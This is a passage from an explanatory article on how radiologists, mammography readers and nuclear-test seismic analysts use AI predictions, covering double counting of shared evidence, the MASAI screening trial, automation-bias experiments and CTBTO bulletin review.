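It was hard to establish who was right because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients a radiologist already suspects of having the condition. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, to read every case with its clinical history. They counted a condition as present if the average of the five radiologists' probabilities was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment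 means agreement with that panel.

### No gain on average

Measured against the panel, the algorithm had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own would have raised the AUROC to 0.88.

The main measure of error is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. A radiologist who gives a 70% probability to a condition that is present has a gap of 0.30. The table shows the average gaps with the X-ray alone and how they changed with more information. Standard errors, which indicate the uncertainty of each estimate, are in brackets.

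| | Gap from the algorithm | Gap from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| **X-ray alone** | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| **Change with algorithm** | −0.040 (0.003) | +0.003 (0.004) |
| **Change with clinical history** | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| **Extra change with both** | +0.002 (0.003) | +0.001 (0.005) |

Seeing the algorithm's predictions brought the radiologists' own predictions about 18% closer to the algorithm's, but no closer to the panel's verdicts. Clinical history reduced the gap between the radiologists and the panel by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the algorithm.

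Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the algorithm when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to measure the effect of high probabilities. Radiologists who had been unsure on their own also did better with the algorithm, but those who had been confident that nothing was there did worse.

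About 48% of the radiologists improved with the algorithm. Yu and colleagues (2024), who analysed the same data, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who were better judges of their own accuracy.

Extra information cannot make someone worse off on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, because they can always ignore it. The losses therefore imply that radiologists made mistakes when combining the algorithm's probabilities with their own judgment.

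### A model of the radiologist's judgement

To combine the evidence correctly, a radiologist should multiply his or her own odds by the *likelihood ratio* of the algorithm's prediction, which is how many times more common that prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Agarwal and colleagues write this rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, and add two weights, following work by the economist David Grether:

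log(odds with the algorithm) = b · log(likelihood ratio) + d · log(own odds)

The weight b measures how strongly radiologists respond to the algorithm, and d measures how strongly they hold to their original view. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio.

The right ratio is not obvious, because the radiologist and the algorithm have looked at the same image. The radiologist should ask how much more common the prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent, counting only X-rays that look to them like this one. A radiologist who overlooks this uses the ratio for all X-rays instead, as if the algorithm had examined something else.

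To see which ratio radiologists use, Agarwal and colleagues took the 11,420 pairs of readings in which the same radiologist judged the same patient for the same condition with and without the algorithm. They took the radiologist's own odds from the reading without the algorithm and estimated the likelihood ratios with a statistical model trained on the panel's verdicts. They then compared three versions of the equation. One ignored the overlap, one allowed for it within a single condition, and one also accounted for the patient's other conditions.

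The version that ignored the overlap fitted much better, with a misfit statistic of 3.3 compared with 32.2 and 29.3. Its estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Radiologists therefore seem to give the algorithm's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and to wrongly treat it as independent of their own.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the algorithm's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 across all X-rays. The logarithms are −1.39 and 1.39, so the equation gives log odds of 0.26 × 1.39 − 0.88 × 1.39 = −0.86, a probability of about 30%. Whether this is under-reliance or over-reliance depends on how much the algorithm's evidence adds to the radiologist's, which can differ between patients. If the evidence is entirely new, the right answer is 50% and the radiologist has moved too little. If the algorithm has only picked up what the radiologist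 already saw, the right answer is still 20% and the radiologist has moved too far.

Distrust does not explain the low weight well. Only 16% of participants thought the algorithm was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose the odds are even before anyone reads the X-ray. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 80%. The algorithm's reading also multiplies the odds by 4. If the two readings are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both rest on the same shadow, the probability stays at 80% because the algorithm's reading adds no new information.

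The difference matters if the patient should have an invasive procedure only when the probability is above 90%. Without the algorithm, the radiologist correctly decides against the procedure. With it, a radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 94% and wrongly recommends the procedure, even though the algorithm read the image correctly.

Giving the algorithm too little weight does not by itself make decisions worse than they would be without it. Suppose the algorithm's evidence really is new, so that 94% is the right answer, but the radiologist gives it a weight of 0.26. The odds rise from 4 to about 5.7, or 85%, and the radiologist decides against the procedure, which is the same mistake they would have made without the algorithm. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would take the radiologist to 92%, and the procedure would rightly go ahead, since the true probability is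 above 99%. A radiologist who under-weights the evidence adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so the correct belief also crosses any threshold that the radiologist's belief crosses. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1, which is close to their estimate of 0.88.

Under-weighting even provides some protection against double counting. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist who counts the shadow twice reaches 85% instead of 94%, which is below the threshold. If the threshold were 83%, though, the decision would still be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for any positive weight, double counting makes the assisted decision worse in some cases.

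Overlooking the overlap can also lead a radiologist to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist sees a shadow that usually leads the algorithm to predict 70%, but this time it predicts 30%. That is surprisingly low for such an X-ray, so it should make the radiologist less worried. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap would instead take the 30% as evidence that the condition is present, because the panel found these conditions in about 15% of cases.

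Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by how the real value of the algorithm's evidence compares with its apparent value to someone who ignores the overlap. A negative change in the table means radiologists moved closer to the panel.

| How the evidence appears | Share of readings | Actual change in gap | Change with correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right direction, not too strong** | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
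| **Right direction, too strong** | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| **Wrong direction** | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes come to +0.002, which is why the algorithm appeared to make no difference. The correct combination would have reduced the gap by almost 0.08, or about a third. Some of that reduction would not come from the algorithm, because the statistical model also corrects for the radiologists' overestimates. They gave an average probability of 23%, while the panel found the condition in 15% of cases.

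### The radiologist or the algorithm, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the prediction should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave. For each level of the algorithm's probability, their policy picks the option with the lowest sum of the expected cost of wrong decisions and $10 for a radiologist's time. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that the median radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies acting when the probability is above a third.

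When the algorithm is confident that airspace opacity is absent, seeing its prediction helps the radiologist, but the algorithm alone does even better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the algorithm is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing the prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction is therefore the best choice in only a few cases.

The shares depend on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the algorithm should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the algorithm's prediction. Even the policy with the fewest costly errors would save about $4.90 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having them read every X-ray.

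If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. But even if a miss cost $10,000, 21% of cases would go to the algorithm alone, because a radiologist who weighed the evidence correctly would never overrule it in those cases.

These calculations treat one condition at a time, whereas a single X-ray can show several. They also assume that radiologists would read X-rays the same way under the new system, but a radiologist who knows that the algorithm has handled the easy cases might become more suspicious of the rest.

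Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol argued more broadly for a clear separation of roles between AI and humans in a July 2025 editorial in a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). They envisage systems that could handle routine tasks, prepare cases and draft reports, though Rajpurkar concedes in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that "we're not there yet". A Swedish breast-screening trial has tried a less drastic division, in which the score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram.

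### How well the conclusion holds up

The main dispute is over using the panel of experts to define the correct answers. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel's verdicts with the average judgement of the other participants, the algorithm fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd, or to the 48th if those participants had not seen the clinical history. This may be because participants share habits that make them agree with one another, or because the five experts happened to read X-rays more like the algorithm does. If the algorithm is only about as good as a typical radiologist, the case for letting it decide alone is weaker.

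The finding that the algorithm produced no average gain is more secure. In six alternative analyses, five with different standards and one with recalibrated probabilities, the algorithm's effect on the gap from the standard ranged from −0.006, an improvement of about 3%, to +0.019. The benefit of clinical history is less certain. It shrank to −0.002, indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities, and disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. The five experts had all seen the history, so a participant who also saw it was more likely to agree with them.

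The results also depend on which conditions are counted. Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the public registration of the repeated-reading design, named broader groups of conditions as its main outcomes. Across all conditions the algorithm made predictions for, its effect was still close to zero, and clinical history reduced the gap by only about 2%.

Recalibration also changes the explanation of why the algorithm did not help. With radiologists' raw probabilities, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. With recalibrated probabilities, b is 0.60 and d is 0.64, so radiologists give the algorithm almost the same weight as their own reading, and too little to both. The version of the equation that ignores the overlap still fits best, although all three versions fit much worse than before. The evidence for double counting is therefore stronger than the evidence that radiologists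 favour their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the analysis of either mistake.

CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only images. Greater accuracy would change which cases the algorithm should decide alone, and access to clinical notes would remove part of the radiologist's advantage. Neither improvement would by itself lead radiologists to account for the evidence they share with the algorithm. Double counting could become a bigger problem if the algorithm used more of what radiologists know, because their evidence would overlap more.

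Training might help more. Participants watched a video, read about the algorithm's past performance, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a short quiz. But Agarwal and colleagues don't mention any feedback on individual cases, which taught people judging coloured dots to correct for overconfident scores. Learning to allow for overlap is probably harder than correcting for overconfidence, because the value of a prediction depends on what the radiologist has already noticed. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before, which suggests ordinary experience is not enough.

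### Overlap and trust in general

On 30 November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a more general model of the same two mistakes. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. He suggests that the display could then show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other information.

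*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model, which describes evidence as a set of cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so if the person knows nine of the AI's ten cues, λ is 0.9. The capabilities of the person, τH, and the AI, τA, measure how informative their cues are. The weight the person gives the AI is β. Kong and colleagues call this trust, but it is closer to reliance because it describes what people do with the AI's evidence.

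For a yes-or-no question with even starting odds, a person who completely ignores the overlap is right with probability

Φ( (τH + β·τA) / √(2(τH + β²·τA + 2βλ·τA)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the strength of the evidence into a probability. Overlap appears only in the denominator, so more of it always lowers accuracy. If there is none, ignoring it costs nothing, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds in a similar model of numerical estimates.

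Kong and colleagues work out when each arrangement is best. If a person ignores overlap, the AI can make them less accurate only when it is weak enough and the overlap (λ) is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the weight they give the AI. With full weight (β = 1) and an overlap of 0.9, the AI reduces their accuracy if its capability is less than 80% of theirs. Halving the weight lowers that limit to 60%, so some undertrust protects against a weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows. But the person then makes less use of a strong AI, and the AI alone outperforms the team at a slightly lower capability.

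Under the formula, this harm can be small. With full weight and an overlap of 0.9, someone who is right 76% of the time alone falls to about 75% at worst. Kong and colleagues' theorem for complete neglect rules out a team that does worse than both of its members, since the AI lowers the person's accuracy only when it is the less capable of the two, and the team then still beats the AI. MIT's announcement, in the longer text that WebWire distributed, nonetheless describes a team with high overlap and high neglect as worse than either member alone.

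Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then saw a response from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across the 2,199 usable answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help. Workers gave the AI about 0.285 of the weight it deserved, similar to the raw estimate for radiologists.

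With GPT-4o, the workers were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. When they disagreed with the model, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed the model 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule using only the worker's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question, whereas the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

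The data could not test the most worrying prediction, that the AI can do harm. At a weight of 0.285, this happens only if the overlap is above about 0.86. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored it completely.

Radiologists would be a better test because they look at the same X-ray as the algorithm. For people who ignore overlap, the model predicts at least a small gain from any AI more capable than they are, unless the overlap is total. Judged by the panel's standard, the algorithm was more capable than most of the radiologists, yet on average they gained nothing from it. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to medicine, but they explain how to fit the model to the radiologists' data, which include all the measurements it needs.

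## Breast screening where the score decides how many people look

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave too little weight to the probabilities they saw while reading an image. A score can also be used before anyone opens the image, to determine how many people will read it. Breast screening suits this use because European programmes normally have two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray), a practice called *double reading*. The radiologists either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and they can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

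The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found a gain of 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and they spend most of their second-reading time on normal images.

Lång and colleagues ran the MASAI trial within Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022. It compared ordinary double reading with triage by software called Transpara.

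### What the radiologists saw, and when

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the trial papers, calling this scale "calibrated" means only that each whole number should cover about a tenth of examinations. A score of 10 therefore means that a mammogram is among the riskiest, not that cancer is nearly certain.

Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. Radiologists could see the score from the start, both in the case list and on the image monitor. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as "10H", and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

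For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas and gave each area its own score. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image. A second radiologist, when there was one, could also see the first one's verdict, as is usual in that part of Sweden. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a different practice in German screening, where two radiologists read independently.

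The radiologists thus saw the score before they judged the image, and the marks only afterwards. Lång and colleagues chose this order to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. But a low score could also make them miss cancers. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more of what they are searching for as it becomes rarer.

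The scores separated the cases well. The table comes from Lång and colleagues' safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, half of whom had the AI-supported procedure.

| Score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–7** | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| **8–9** | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| **10 (including 10H)** | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |
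| **10H alone** | Two | 490 | 136 | 1 in 3.6 |

The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged 10H, and 136 of them had cancer. They cleared the other 301, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The table includes only cancers that screening found, so it can't show how many of those 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed. This omission may also make low scores look safer than they were.

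### What the trial can claim

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these were visible on the earlier mammogram and some had not yet developed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis.

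| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Readings** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The numbers of readings come from an earlier report on the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025). Readings fell by 44.2%. Almost all of the reduction came from skipping the second reading for scores of 1 to 9, since the number of consensus meetings barely changed.

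MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The procedure passed because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers can therefore claim that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without an increase in interval cancers of a fifth or more, but not that the AI reduced interval cancers.

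Much of the publicity made stronger claims. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits the Lancet as its source, reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers as a finding. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls the same figure a clinically relevant improvement. It comes from 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without. The headline about aggressive cancers is based on 43 against 59, and a rough calculation from those counts gives a ratio between 0.49 and 1.08. Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

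The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but interval cancers fell by much less than the number of extra cancers found. Screening found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Chance aside, the rest must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later round or that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues give some evidence against the second possibility. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to progress. If the AI brought diagnoses forward, the group screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find at the next round.

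Recalls rose slightly, from 1,027 to 1,110, but false alarms hardly changed (765 and 772). The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, and all 16 worked at one unit. Most were experienced, and two had helped design the trial. Less experienced radiologists might respond to the score differently.

### Three changes at once

Unlike double reading, the MASAI procedure used a score to decide how many radiologists read each image, marked suspicious areas for them and showed them the score. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, so it cannot show whether radiologists found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they paid more attention to cases with high scores, or both. It also cannot show whether displaying the score helped, since the software could have routed the cases without displaying it.

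Hernström and colleagues suspect that the display contributed to MASAI's larger gain in cancer detection. AI raised detection by 29% in MASAI, compared with only 4–5% in two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's information only at the consensus meeting. But the studies also used different software, which could explain the gap just as well.

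In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same algorithm on the control group's mammograms, which will let them compare women with the same score across the two groups. The comparison will be informative for scores of 10, because both groups had two readers and differed only in what the radiologists saw and in the instruction about 10H. For lower scores, it will mix the effect of the display with the effect of having one reader instead of two, since one radiologist raises fewer false alarms than two do, whatever the screen displays. Separating the effects of the number of readers, the display and the 10H instruction would require a trial with more groups, including one in which the score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram but stays hidden from them.

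### Radiologists given wrong advice

Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of advice, and their results are much more worrying. In the best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

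| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderate** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

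The experiment does not show how much of the drop the AI caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, so some of the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder. A wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. MASAI's radiologists saw a score that ranked mammograms by risk rather than a probability.

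*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a newer experiment at the University of Nottingham that compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with commercial software that marked areas and gave each a suspicion score. The full results appeared in July 2026. Where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking data also showed that they looked at these images slightly less intently.

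False marks had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms where the software had marked something, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. On one such image, six of the ten readers wrongly saw a reason for recall when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, which had scored the marked areas at 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores beside suspicious areas may have reassured them. So these readers over-relied on the software mainly when it marked nothing. This is a particular concern for a procedure like MASAI's, in which only one radiologist reads mammograms scored 1 to 7, with no marks shown.

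Hiding the advice until the reader has decided might reduce this effect. In *PRAIM Studie*, a German study of 461,818 women, a "safety net" prompted radiologists to review a decision they had already made, and they could accept or reject its suggestion. But judging first doesn't remove the AI's influence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing the AI's level of suspicion. They changed categories about equally often for two reasons: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI, so they could become surer of a diagnosis without having seen anything new.

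### Radiologists who overruled correct alarms

Readers can also reject good advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's software in past cases from 50,000 women at two NHS centres. Pairs of human readers then settled the cases that needed *arbitration*, the British counterpart of a consensus meeting. The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they knew which women had later developed cancer, but the arbitrators did not.

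Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, roughly double the 15.4% flagged by two human readers. Arbitration removed most of this advantage, leaving the figures at 8.8% and 5.9%. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer for recall.

Not all of these cases count as under-reliance. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the software had marked the wrong place. The software was right to flag these women, but a reader who checked the marked spot had good reason to reject the software's result. In 24 cases, though, the software had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. The arbitrators often had earlier mammograms to compare, and in about two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them, they said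 these images had changed their decision. Contextual validation can therefore mislead, for instance if a patch looks harmless because it has hardly changed.

The arbitrators were still right to be sceptical in general. Arbitration raised specificity in the AI group from 88.2% to 96.8%, sparing about 3,900 women without cancer from recall. But because so many of the cases are false alarms, a reader who becomes quicker to dismiss cases will almost inevitably dismiss some real cancers too.

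### How strong over-reliance and a good trial result fit together

The laboratory results don't contradict MASAI, because a test set contains far more AI errors than ordinary screening does. In Nottingham, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases and had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If readers' detection rate for those 14 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about 4.5 more cancers. To offset that, their detection rate for the other 26 would have to rise by about 17 points.

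Now suppose that the software misses 15 of every 100 cancers and readers over-rely on it just as badly. They lose about 5 of the 15, but an improvement of 6 points on the other 85 is enough to break even. In general, if the software misses a share m of cancers and its silence lowers detection of those by L, the break-even improvement on the rest is

m × L / (1 − m)

The 15% figure is close to the share of cancers found in MASAI's safety analysis that had scored below 10 (36 of 244). The true share is probably higher, because that count leaves out undetected cancers. If it were 25%, the break-even improvement would be about 11 points.

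The same weighting applies to Dratsch and colleagues' results. Inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of cases right if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, but about 77% if only 5% were. Their accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions would be 20% either way. A screening trial reports something closer to the weighted average, so its overall result can be good even when accuracy on rare cases is very poor. The calculation assumes that radiologists stay equally alert when errors are rare, which may not be true.

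Reader studies also show a benefit on cases the AI gets right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists were better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without when they used AI than when they read alone, in a set where half the women had cancer.

The number of readers explains less of the difference between the laboratory and MASAI than it might seem to. Participants in the laboratory worked alone, whereas in MASAI a second radiologist could correct the first on any case with a score of 10. There is some evidence that people do check a machine's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. But in MASAI only cases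 the software had rated as suspicious got a second reader. A cancer with a low score was read by one radiologist, who had just seen that score and so had less reason to expect cancer.

Few cancers had low scores, which protected the trial's result. Radiologists found six among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7. If they had missed another six, that would still be far fewer than the 41 additional cancers found in the AI group compared with the control group at that stage. More cancers could have been missed at scores of 8 and 9, where single reading found 30. Any missed there that surfaced within two years are already counted as interval cancers, which did not increase.

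The gain in cancer detection grew from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as they learned the results for women they had recalled, though the difference could also be chance. If growing trust contributed, it was based on one-sided feedback, because radiologists learn quickly whether a recalled woman has cancer but may wait years to learn that they cleared a woman who had it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance over time. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening.

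## Seismic analysts who monitor nuclear tests

At the International Data Centre in Vienna, analysts review every event on the software's list and then search for events the software left out. The Swedish screening trial, by contrast, used a score to decide which mammograms needed only one reader.

The Centre serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has 187 signatories but will take effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Until then, a preparatory commission runs the Centre provisionally. The commission is usually called CTBTO, after the future treaty organisation. By the end of 2025, CTBTO had certified 293 of 321 planned monitoring stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations record seismic waves in the ground, some record sound in the ocean, some record infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, and some sample the air for radioactive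 material.

The analysts decide which signals come from real events, and where and when each event happened. Member states then judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Nearly all the events are natural. Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that six of the 666,465 events the Centre published from 2000 to 2020 were announced nuclear tests, all by North Korea.

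### One event, from detection to bulletin

Software at the International Data Centre looks for sudden rises in the signal from each station and records each one as a *detection*. Working out which detections at different stations came from the same event is harder. A program called Global Association (GA), written in the 1990s, does this by searching a grid of cells that covers the Earth. It assumes that one detection came from an event in a particular cell, predicts when and from which direction the waves would reach other stations, and collects the detections that fit. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes the method.

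GA produces three Standard Event Lists (SELs), each with more data than the last. The analysts' work leads to the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB).

| List | When it is ready | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **SEL1** | 1 hour after the data arrive | First list, from primary seismic stations and ocean stations |
| **SEL2** | 4 hours | Infrasound, and data requested from auxiliary seismic stations |
| **SEL3** | 6 hours | Further requested data and data that arrived late |
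| **REB** | Target of 10 days | Analysts' corrections, rejections and additions |

Auxiliary stations send data only on request, and the software bases its requests on events it has already listed. If GA misses the noon earthquake in SEL1, the auxiliary stations that could have confirmed it may never get a request.

Qorbani, Wang and colleagues list five steps in the analysts' work in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. Analysts first correct or reject each event in SEL3. They then review extra candidates suggested by scanning software. Next, they search the recordings for events still missing. The fourth step is a review of locations and measurements, and the fifth is a check on quality and consistency. Every event they accept goes into the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), and those with stronger evidence also go into the REB.

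The 10-day target applies only while the Centre operates provisionally. Once the treaty is in force, the REB will be due within two days. Commercial reviewers of gunshot sounds have far less time than that, because police are waiting for their answer.

### What the analysts check

Analysts first check the arrival time. Software often marks the start of a weak wave slightly too early or too late, which shifts the calculated location, so analysts move the mark by eye.

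They also check direction and speed. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over the ground, and a wave reaches some sensors slightly before others. The delays give the direction the wave came from and its *slowness*, the inverse of its apparent speed across the array. A wave from a distant source comes up steeply and crosses the array quickly, so its slowness is low. If a detection arrives at the right moment for an earthquake in Japan but came from the direction of Chile, the timing was probably a coincidence.

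Analysts must also name each wave correctly, because an event produces several that travel by different paths. One of them, called pP, goes up from the source, reflects off the surface and arrives after the direct wave, with a delay that increases with the depth of the source. Nobody can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres down, so an analyst who wrongly places an explosion that deep may rule it out as a test.

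Finally, an event has to fit the records of all the stations, including those that detected nothing. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, explain that GA builds events only from stations with detections, so it can combine unrelated signals from distant stations into an event that never happened. Analysts' contextual validation therefore includes checking whether a sensitive station close to the supposed earthquake recorded nothing.

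Graham and Le Bras found that analysts had retimed 47% of the arrivals in reviewed events, renamed 32% and added 23%.

Written criteria then determine which list an event belongs in. For the LEB, the location must use at least three seismic stations in different places, two infrasound stations or two ocean stations. Analysts can also save an event of particular interest. The REB requires three primary stations and a total weight of at least 4.6, summed over the arrival times, directions and slownesses used to locate the event. GA also applies event criteria, but analysts apply theirs to corrected measurements, so an event can fail after an analyst removes a stray arrival or pass after the analyst adds one that the software missed.

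The criteria set a minimum amount of evidence but don't measure how likely an event is to be real. An event that barely meets them appears in the same bulletin as one that dozens of stations recorded.

They also leave the Centre with little to say about very weak signals, since a signal recorded at only one station cannot satisfy a three-station rule. In February 2026, an American official claimed that a magnitude 2.75 signal, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan in June 2020, came from a Chinese nuclear test. China denied it. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence. *O explozie detectată seismic indică un posibil test nuclear al Chinei* (Moise, 2026) relays the exchange from Reuters.

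### Why the totals do not give a rejection rate

Between June 1999 and May 2023, the software produced about 1,270,000 SEL3 events, while the analysts released 945,000 LEB events and 760,000 REB events. The difference between the SEL3 and REB totals suggests that analysts rejected 510,000 candidates, or 40% of the SEL3 total.

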